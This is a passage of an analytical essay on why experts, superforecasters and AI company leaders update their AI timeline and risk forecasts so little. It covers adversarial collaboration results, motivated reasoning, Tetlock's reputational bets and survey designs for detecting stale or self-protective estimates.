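| Result of the evaluation | Concerned person's chance of it | Their risk estimate afterwards | Sceptic's chance of it | Their risk estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities found | 30% | 39% | 1% | 1% |
| Not found | 70% | 19% | 99% | 0.09% |

The sceptic and the concerned person begin 24.9 points apart. The sceptic expects the evaluation to narrow the gap to an average of 19.1 points, because the sceptic thinks the concerned person will almost certainly come down to 19%. The concerned person expects an average gap of 24.6 points, almost unchanged. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so any convergence they expect has to come from the other person. That requires them to disagree about how the evaluation will turn out, and most of the cruxes produced too little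 such disagreement.

The 5% applies to a single question. Several results together could have a much larger effect, or they could provide mostly the same information. The institute didn't ask about combinations because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. The calculation also assumes that people know how they would react to news. Karger says in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode that he has seen no good data on whether they do.

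Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI turned out to be weak cruxes in the disagreement about risk, though both are obviously evidence about timelines. A participant could therefore revise their timeline considerably after a new benchmark result without changing their risk estimate. A record of the risk estimates alone would make them look as if they had not updated at all.

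### Whether the participants engaged

Poor engagement is a plausible explanation for why few participants in XPT changed their minds. Experts and superforecasters had already been forecasting for months when the two groups met, on an online platform with no minimum hours. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger, who followed the discussions, thought some were excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He suspects that the people who left wouldn't have moved much anyway, but nobody can check this.

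This explanation fits the 2023 project less well, because participants spent far more time on one subject and the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader noticed a gap. The concerned group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and the sceptics' summary of that position left this out. The concerned participants also spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics. Still, Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

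Selection matters more, because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through XPT without being won over. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI researcher with no firm view would respond to the same arguments. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics defended the result in the comments, pointing out that sceptics who found flaws in their reasoning could have raised their estimates by a few points. That is fair, but the median shows only that most of them didn't, since up to five of the 11 could have done so without changing it.

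Disputes in other areas of research don't often convert people either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars had run new studies together and had new results to learn from, whereas the AI participants mostly had arguments about existing evidence.

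### Different starting points

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann showing that, under certain conditions, rational people can't continue to disagree. The theorem applies to people who follow Bayes' rule and start with identical priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. If their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be the same.

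For example, two people might both start at 50% and then each see a different piece of evidence. One moves to 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the other to 33%, which is odds of 1 to 2. When they announce these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without being told what it was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both people multiply 3 by ½, get odds of 1.5 to 1, and settle on 60%.

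The argument only works if people have identical priors, which is doubtful in practice. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. To reach the concerned group's 25%, or 1 to 3, they would need evidence 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Five independent results that each tripled the odds would multiply them by only 243. The participants were unlikely to be able to show each other evidence that strong in eight weeks.

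The institute's account of the discussions supports this reading. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity very unlikely. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. Each group judged the risk by a different part of history, and no evidence from 2023 could show which was the right one to use.

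XPT contains another clue. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, of the chance that asteroids or other natural causes would wipe out humanity by 2100. History provides a base rate for such events, so different priors should matter much less. On AI there is no base rate, and the estimates were far apart. (Few people have a reputation that depends on the danger from asteroids, though, so the contrast doesn't rule out less innocent explanations.)

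Different priors justify a gap between two people's forecasts, but they don't quite justify ignoring each other's views. Each participant learned that well-informed people had studied the same question for weeks and reached a different answer, and that is also evidence. To leave their forecasts unchanged, participants had to think the other group's opinion contained almost no information. They had some grounds for this, since superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range geopolitical questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that short-range accuracy in XPT did not predict people's views on long-range risk.

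In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the lack of movement in XPT puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians. They prefer the explanation that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where no result would soon show they were wrong. In support, they report that people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

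The pattern in the forecasts fits their explanation, but it is also consistent with different priors. Karger pointed out in the interview that a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve look alike, so people who disagree completely about 2100 may expect nearly the same thing in two years. The overestimates are harder to explain by priors, because a careful forecaster who knows their view is unusual should expect other people to be less worried and should adjust for that fully.

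### Long chains of argument

Sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while concerned participants were more willing to rely on them. Small differences over each step can produce a large difference in the conclusion. Suppose catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 26%, while someone who gives each a 32% chance arrives at 0.1%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, although neither person holds an extreme view about any single step.

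The concerned group could apply the same calculation to survival. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has a 95% chance, the risk of catastrophe is again 26%. Multiplying probabilities can't settle the groups' disagreement about whether it is catastrophe or survival that requires many things to happen.

It would be reasonable to distrust long arguments in general, since most elaborate arguments about the future have turned out wrong. In the comments, one superforecaster who had taken part in XPT added that an argument should lose credibility when it fails to move careful people who have spent many hours on it. Another reader thought the concerned group had no choice but to argue at length, because people who predict something unprecedented have to explain why the future will differ from the past, while their opponents can just cite the past.

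It would help to know whether each group applies the same standard to arguments outside AI. If concerned participants accept long arguments only when they are about AI, or sceptics reject them only then, that group may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. The institute has suggested repeating the exercise on other subjects, partly to find out.

Sceptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their forecasts, as their response to the METR question shows. It counts in their favour that they named this evidence in advance. But even a tenfold increase would bring their estimate only to 1%, so distrust of theory explains only part of the gap.

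### Waiting for one's own side

The questions that mattered most to each group were about its own members. Concerned participants expected to revise their estimates most if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, changed their minds by 2030. Sceptics expected to revise most if XPT's superforecasters, asked again in 2030, gave at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Neither question was among those that mattered most to the other group.

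This could be conformity, in which people adopt the opinions of those whose approval they want. The institute thinks information is the more likely explanation. If people whose reasoning a sceptic trusts have become ten times as worried by 2030, something surprising has probably happened, and the sceptic can take it seriously without knowing what it was. The institute hasn't yet distinguished between these explanations.

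The groups' own forecasts partly explain their lack of interest in each other's opinions, which looks tribal. A concerned participant at 25% would learn little from superforecasters rising to 5%, because they already think the superforecasters are far too low. A sceptic at 0.1% has almost no room to fall if alignment researchers become less worried.

Relying on trusted peers can also make a group slower to update its forecasts, even when nobody cares about approval. If every superforecaster waits for the others to revise, each may hold a small piece of evidence that would justify a revision, but none will reveal it by revising. Their forecasts would then stay unchanged for longer than the evidence warrants, and change together once a few people revise.

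## Whether errors follow interest, reputation or group loyalty

An expert who waits for trusted colleagues to revise first may be using them as a source of information, or may be afraid of losing their approval. Similarly, the head of an AI company may name an early date because it attracts investors, or because the company's next model is impressive. To blame an error on motive, a critic has to show that people with the same information gave different answers because they had different things to gain. Hardly any evidence on AI timelines meets that standard, and some simple predictions about bias in forecast dates have turned out to be wrong.

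### How a motive can change a date

Several motives could affect timelines, some making them shorter and others longer. Someone who hopes that AI will cure diseases or extend their life may want it to arrive soon. AI companies can use near dates to attract investors and recruits, and researchers who have spent their careers on the dangers of AI look more important if the dangers are close. But an academic may lose standing by giving a date that colleagues consider alarmist, and a well-known sceptic would be embarrassed to adopt the dates of people they have mocked.

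Some people may state forecast dates they don't believe, which is salesmanship rather than motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) explains how people can come to believe what suits them. Someone who wants a particular conclusion still tries to be rational, and looks for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Without noticing, they remember helpful facts more readily and examine unwelcome studies more harshly. If they can't find a plausible justification, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

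In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, so a prior belief that caffeine was safe probably doesn't explain the heavy consumers' doubt. Women showed the difference only when the article described the health risks as serious, which means the extra doubt appeared only among people for whom the article was very bad news.

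Most research on motivated reasoning lacks this kind of control, as Kunda acknowledges. In a well-known experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more faults in research that contradicted their view. They may have been protecting their opinions, or they may have thought a surprising result probably came from a bad method. An AI sceptic who criticises a chart of rapid progress could be doing so for either reason.

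People can reason their way to a conclusion they want only if it seems plausible, so motivated reasoning should distort forecasts most where the evidence is weakest. A forecaster can't easily believe that a benchmark score will stay at 20% when it is rising every month, but can find a respectable argument for AGI in 2030 or in 2080. In the AI Digest survey, people with short and long timelines scored about equally on questions about 2025, but this doesn't rule out bias in their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

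Asking experts to justify their answers may not help much. People reason more carefully if they expect to defend a judgment, but in the experiments Kunda cites, this expectation helped only if they had it before they saw the evidence. AI experts have usually absorbed years of evidence before survey researchers ask for their reasons.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan applied a similar idea to group loyalty and called it identity-protective cognition. A person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can do them great harm if their friends despise it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a table of figures on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People were more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and this was true even of those who were good with numbers.

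Experts forecasting AI timelines have a similar incentive to side with their group, because an individual forecast has no effect on when AGI arrives but can affect what colleagues think of the forecaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes the online argument about AI risk as increasingly tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". This makes it plausible that some experts give estimates that protect their group identity, but it isn't evidence that any particular expert has done so.

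### Political experts who said in advance what should move them

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes how he tested whether experts respond to evidence as they said they would. He asked specialists in world politics to make what he called reputational bets.

1. Before the outcome was known, each expert said how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work, compared with a rival account.
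2. They also said how likely the possible outcomes were if their own account was right, and how likely if the rival account was right.
3. After the outcome, they said how confident they were now.

The first two sets of answers determine what the third should be. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in their own account. They say a government has a 20% chance of falling if that account is right and a 60% chance if the rival account is right. The government then falls. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should drop to 44%:

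0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

An expert who drops only to 65% has made about a fifth of the change that their own earlier answers require. This standard depends only on the expert's own view of the evidence, so they can't reply that the critic started from different beliefs.

Experts who won their bets became more confident, as they had said they should, but those who lost changed their views much less than their own answers required. The shortfall was greatest among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explain most things by one big idea, and smaller among "foxes", who draw on many. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* also follows experts' reactions as real events confirm or contradict their forecasts, and examines how far they fall back on "belief-system defenses" when they are wrong.

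Tetlock heard seven main defenses:

- The forecast depended on a condition that was never met.
- An unforeseeable shock from outside intervened.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- The forecast was wrong only on timing, and the event is still coming.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- An unlikely outcome happened to occur, which was bad luck.

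(The investment research site CXO Advisory picks out timing, close calls and bad luck in its summary of the book.)

Any of these defenses may be true. A 20% event happens one time in five, and some governments do survive by a few votes. But experts used the defenses mainly when their forecasts had failed, which is suspicious. Experts whose forecasts came true by a few votes were almost wrong, but they seldom said so.

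Forecasters don't need to defend vague predictions afterwards. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Someone who says AGI "might" arrive by 2027 can claim to have been right whether or not it does.

AI forecasters can especially easily blame a missed prediction on timing, because they can always say that AGI is still coming. Sceptics can similarly say that their condition was not met, because a machine passed the test they named but not in a way that would show real intelligence. Readers can check for bias by asking whether the forecaster would have raised the same objection if the result had gone the other way.

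Tetlock studied political experts, and AI researchers may be better or worse at updating their views as they said they would. The 2023 adversarial collaboration could test this directly, because its participants said in advance how the answer to each possible crux should change their estimates of the risk from AI. Asking them again once the answers are known would show how closely their actual changes match those they promised.

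### Whether predictors expect AI just in time to save them

One charge of wishful thinking is the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested it on public predictions going back to 1950. Of 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. For 55 of them, the researchers could also estimate when the predictor was likely to die.

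Of the 55 predicted dates, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would have fallen that close by chance, so there is little sign that predictors tended to choose dates near their own expected deaths.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked a later version of the same data in another way. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a 50-year wait and a 60-year-old a 20-year wait, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was practically zero (−0.017).

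These tests rule out a strong effect of one wish on forecasts. They don't show that hopes have no influence, because they concern human-level AI, which wouldn't obviously save anybody's life. The Maes-Garreau law may hold better for technologies that promise survival directly. Pattie Maes reportedly found that people who predicted uploading minds into computers put it at about the time they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

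AI Impacts suggests a broader test of whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. The AI Digest survey provides rough evidence. Most respondents had short timelines, but three-quarters of respondents also gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, as Epoch AI reports.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave earlier dates than the most-cited AI researchers. They also gave a higher average chance of an existential catastrophe (24% against 8%) and a slightly higher chance of an extremely good outcome (28% against 20%). People who expect AI soon therefore seem to expect large consequences, both good and bad.

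This counts against simple wishful thinking but is consistent with another motive. Someone who works on AGI or its dangers may want the subject to be important, and an early date and extreme consequences would both make it important. Self-selection explains the pattern just as well, because people who already think AI will be important and near have good reason to attend a conference about it.

### The safe distance of twenty years

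A predictor who wants attention without embarrassment has reason to choose a date close enough to matter but too distant to be checked during their career. Armstrong and Sotala discuss this incentive as a possible reason for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. In their data, 34% of the predictions they labelled as expert fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the other predictions. They considered this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

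If forecasters chose dates to protect their reputations, older ones should also give shorter waiting times, but waiting times had almost no correlation with age. A researcher of 60 could safely name a date ten years away, while a researcher of 30 would need one about 40 years away. Perhaps 20 years feels safe at any age. Forecasters who honestly believed in a constant yearly chance of AGI would also keep predicting it the same number of years away, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds little evidence that the cluster comes from a bias.

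The study's more famous finding, that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs', came from a misread spreadsheet, according to Grace (2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*), and Armstrong and Sotala agree. If experts' predictions did look like amateurs', it would be hard to credit experts with any special information, and motive or habit would explain more of what they say.

The column used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was justified, and "expert authority" was one of the methods listed. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore be counted as an amateur, and an outsider who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups.

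Armstrong then compared the predictions by the predictor's actual field, which gave a very different result.

| Predictor | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people in the field clearly gave earlier dates than outsiders. They may have known more, or cared more about the result. Forecasts still clustered at 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

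### Professions and employers

AGI researchers have a stake in early dates because they are trying to build what they are predicting. In 2015 they expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by 60 years or more.

AGI researchers can expect human-level AI sooner than other researchers do even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose 100 researchers' forecasts are spread evenly from 10 to 110 years. If the ten most optimistic take up AGI research, their average forecast will be 15 years and the other 90 researchers' will be 65. The two groups are then 50 years apart, although nobody has changed their mind. The average for all 100 is 60 years, so the AGI group's average is 45 years below it, while the other group's is only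 5 years above.

AGI researchers expect AI roughly two decades sooner than other AI researchers do. Optimists might be more likely to enter the field, but AGI researchers might also know more about their subject, or underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people in most occupations do. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* tried to separate these explanations by the shape of the forecast curves and concluded that all of them would produce similar curves. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that if the known reasons for the difference all push the same way, selection can account for at most the full two decades or so. The same reasoning limits how much self-interest could shift one group's dates relative to the other's.

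Müller and Bostrom found a smaller gap when they asked both groups the same question. They defined HLMI less strictly than later surveys did, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among AGI conference attendees, 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers, 2050 among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI.

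The ten-year difference between the first two groups could reflect interest, selection or knowledge. It could also reflect who was asking, because the survey's authors had organised or hosted the AGI conferences and the attendees knew it. With only 29 answers from the most-cited researchers, chance may have contributed too.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists in the first three surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It compared the groups in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the professions seem to differ very little, and none was consistently more optimistic.

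LEAP's result is evidence against the idea that people's timelines depend on who pays them. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If all 20 had given extremely high forecasts and the other 56 had answered like everyone else, the industry median would have risen only to the 68th percentile of those 56 forecasts (the 38th, counting up from the lowest). A comparison between groups of this size could easily miss that difference. The result is therefore much better evidence about professions than about the leading companies.

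Field asked 111 AI experts, grouped by type of job, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86. They also rated the claim that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Industry respondents averaged 2.29, slightly below the academics' 2.40, although a commercial interest in current products should have pushed their ratings higher. Safety researchers averaged 3.57.

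The safety researchers stand out, but there were only about ten, and most came from a single fellowship programme. They may have chosen safety work because they already thought AGI was near. The first statement also combines a date with a judgment about what is worth worrying about, so two people who expect AGI in the same year could answer it differently.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Ignorance of these ideas might make experts complacent, but experts who find the subject silly also have no reason to read about it.

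### The record of company leaders

Company leaders have the most money at stake, and they also see new models before anyone else. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that the public should be sceptical of people who assess a technology they have a political or financial stake in. They cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. By that standard, the confidence of some chief executives is suspicious. But a stake doesn't make a forecast wrong, and some of the leaders' forecasts can now be checked.

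| Leader | Forecast made | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | His company and its partners will solve a Millennium Prize problem within 12 to 18 months | An AI seems to have solved it after 20 months, but it was OpenAI's |
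| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed for the software industry as a whole |
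| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Not at the early end; open until May 2030 |

The misses differ in size. Musk's was large, since even in the spring of 2026 the best measured time horizon at 80% success was only about three hours. But "increasingly likely" isn't a probability, so the forecast can't strictly be scored. Amodei's March forecast is also hard to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant. On unemployment, Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on jobs or economic growth.

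All three forecasts whose deadlines have passed were too early, as we would expect from a commercial motive. But they are a poor sample, because people remember and repeat leaders' boldest statements. Todd judges that the leaders were only a little too optimistic overall. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Hassabis's forecast is well within that range. Musk's has not yet fallen outside it, because he allowed one year, and three times that runs until about the end of 2027.

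An error that is small over six months may grow over longer periods. If leaders tend to be a year early, Amodei's forecast for the end of 2027 would come true by the end of 2028. If they tend to underestimate waiting times by a factor of up to three, the three years he allowed could become nine, ending at the start of 2034. The short-range record fits both patterns, so leaders who were "only a little" early over six months could still be years early about AGI.

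The leaders did better than most other forecasters in this period. Private information is a natural explanation, but someone who always gives early dates will also look well informed when progress speeds up. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing how leaders revise their forecasts when progress slows, and whether they ever move them later.

There is a little evidence on whether forecasters' errors follow their interests. In FutureSearch's chart of published forecasts, Amodei moved to a later date during 2025, against his apparent commercial interest. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected technology executives of always predicting the breakthrough the same number of years away. Hassabis has not done that. His date moved closer during a year of fast progress, a change that either an honest forecaster or a salesman might report.

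It is unclear whether alarming timelines are good for AI companies' business. A forecast of 20% unemployment may impress investors, but it also invites regulation. Company leaders may sincerely believe what they say. Anthropic's staff said in a company survey that they expected very fast progress, which would be surprising if leaders predicted near dates only to attract investors. The staff have a financial interest too, so their agreement is better evidence that the forecasts are sincere than that they are accurate.

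### How much motive could explain

Financial interest doesn't explain the largest errors in recent AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and they have much less to gain from an AGI date than company leaders do. A reputation for sober judgment could have made superforecasters reluctant to predict anything dramatic, but the public has no such reputation to protect. Unfamiliarity with AI and a habit of expecting fast trends to slow down explain both groups' errors more simply.

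Motive could explain some of the differences between experts. In surveys that compared AGI researchers with other AI researchers, their forecasts were one or two decades apart, though selection and knowledge probably account for some of that gap. Randomly assigning respondents to one of two question formats moved the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years, and describing the milestone as full automation of labor instead moved it by more than 50. Differences in employers or loyalties can't explain either effect, because the same population of researchers answered both versions.

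Comparing groups can't reveal a bias that all of them share. If all AI researchers wanted their field to matter, or all feared looking foolish, their forecasts could be wrong by decades even if academics and company staff agreed. Motives may therefore have a considerable effect on forecasts of AI timelines, but the existing evidence doesn't show how many years they add or subtract.

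## Survey designs that can expose stale or self-protective estimates

An unchanged forecast doesn't show why an expert kept it. Survey organisers can find out more because they control what respondents see before answering, who will see their answers and when they are asked again. Researchers have tried some of these designs on AI, though mostly for questions about its risks rather than its arrival date.

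### Asking again before anything has happened

Organisers first need to know how much people's answers vary when there is no reason for them to change. They can measure this by asking the same people the same question again after about two weeks, without showing them their first answers. If little has happened in AI in the meantime, most of the changes are noise.

Suppose experts are asked more than once for the probability of AGI by 2040, and their answers change with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over two weeks and 10 over a year. If the two-week changes are all noise, and the noise is the same size over a year and unrelated to real changes of opinion, the real changes over the year have a standard deviation of √(10² − 6²), or 8 points. If the one-year figure were also 6, and the average had not moved, the answers would show no response to the year's news. That would suggest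 stale forecasts, unless the news was roughly what the experts had expected.

Changes in people's answers over the fortnight can also be a misleading measure of noise. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the noise look too small. Others may think about the question properly only after the first survey, so the change in their answer is a real improvement rather than noise.

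Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated panels could separate real updating from noise. But the AI panels described so far had gaps of nine months or three years between surveys, which is far too long to measure noise alone.

### Asking what people know about recent results

Organisers can test for staleness directly by asking respondents for a forecast and for their guess at the current record on a relevant benchmark. They then reveal the true record and ask for the forecast again. If a respondent guesses that the longest time horizon is 1.5 hours, learns that it is three, and moves their forecast from 2030 to 2028, their first forecast was stale.

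A respondent who gets the record wrong and then keeps the same estimate is harder to interpret. They may be stubborn, or they may have good reasons to think the benchmark unimportant. A changed estimate isn't conclusive either, since some people will revise theirs only because the organisers seem to think the figure matters.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the current time horizon alongside the forecasting question. This helps respondents who haven't kept up, but it also hides which respondents those were. Asking everyone to guess the current time horizon before showing it would preserve that information.

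The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The respondents may have had an outdated idea of what models could do, or they may have known the current scores and expected slow progress. Asking them to estimate the current scores would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

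### Recording promises about future evidence

Organisers could adapt Tetlock's reputational bets, which he used with political experts, to AI timelines. They would ask each respondent how likely a milestone is, what their forecast would be if it were met, and what it would be if it were missed. After a judge ruled on the milestone, they would ask for the forecast again.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the first half of this procedure in a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much within two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

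| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The hypothetical result reduced the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. The superforecasters' odds of a threefold acceleration rose by a factor of 2.5, so they treated the result as about 2.5 times as likely if that acceleration was coming as it would be otherwise. The experts' median hardly moved. The experts may have expected such systems anyway, or individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. If the milestone is met and the experts' median stays at 20%, it will match the group's conditional forecast.

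Hypothetical high scores on RE-Bench, whose problems take about a day, made little difference to the experts or the superforecasters because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

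The groups also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use in one year. Superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and experts gave each more than 18%. When the groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, their estimates rose by similar factors, so the gap between them remained. Anyone who later checks whether forecasters updated as they said they would should therefore compare odds as well as percentage points, since a superforecaster who triples a 0.2% estimate has raised it by only 0.4 points.

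METR calls the results suggestive, because the sample was small and unrepresentative, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. It has not reported comparing the participants' later forecasts with their promises.

### An invented example of a broken promise

Imagine a respondent who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. They say they would move to 40% if an AI system completed a month-long research project by the end of 2027. The milestone is met, and the respondent moves to 23%.

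Suppose a respondent gives a forecast of 20%, says they would move to 40% if a milestone is reached, and answers 23% after it is reached. They have made 3 points of a promised 20-point change. However, if answers typically vary by 5 points over two weeks without relevant news, 23% can't be distinguished from no change. The promise may also have been careless. If the respondent gave the milestone a 30% chance, they would have to fall to about 11% after a miss to be consistent, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%. A respondent who says they would stay at 20% after a miss has not thought the promise through.

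Four follow-ups would help to explain the shortfall.

| Possible explanation | Follow-up | Answer that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Remind a random half of such respondents what they promised, then ask for the forecast again | Those who receive the reminder move most of the way to 40% |
| A reinterpreted milestone | Ask whether the result meets the original wording, and why | "No", for a reason the respondent also applies to results they like |
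| Offsetting news | Ask what the forecast would be today if the milestone had been missed | About 5% |
| Self-protection | Assign similar respondents at random to answer anonymously or under their names | The anonymous group moves much closer to 40% |

The 5% follows from the respondent's own promise to move to 40% after a success and 11.4% after a failure, which implies that the odds should be about 5.2 times as high after a success. Dividing odds of 0.30, or 23%, by 5.2 gives a probability of about 5%. If the respondent instead says 21%, the milestone has barely affected their forecast. To explain the whole shortfall from 40% to 23%, the other news would have to be about 2.2 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by 2035 as if it will, and the respondent should be able to say what that news was.

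None of these answers is conclusive. A reminder refreshes memory but also pressures people to look consistent. A self-protective expert may sincerely believe that the milestone doesn't count. Organisers can make that excuse harder to use by appointing the judge in advance and asking every respondent at the start what would lead them to discount a success.

### How reliable the promises are

People may also break a promise because they misjudged how they would react. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) tested this in *Contingent Belief Updating* with two bags of coloured balls. A computer chose a bag and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated the probability that it came from each bag. Some saw the ball's colour first, while others said what they would estimate if it were a particular colour. Estimates for a hypothetical colour varied more and were over 50% further from the correct probability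 than estimates made after seeing the ball. Participants also under-reacted more when the colour was hypothetical.

*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) theorizes that this might happen because people work out how a hypothetical fact would affect their other beliefs less fully than they do for a known fact. If AI experts do the same, they will tend to promise updates that are too small, and should update more than promised when the evidence arrives. A group that updates less than it promised would then be falling short of a promise that was already likely to be too small. One person's shortfall could still come from noise in their promise.

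Aina and colleagues found that asking about both colours together removed the extra error, but only when the two colours were equally informative. AI milestones seldom meet that condition, because a success can be strong evidence of fast progress while a failure by a particular date shows little.

The closest real comparison of forecasts before and after a result concerns biological risk. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before revealing the results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with only the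 internet.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

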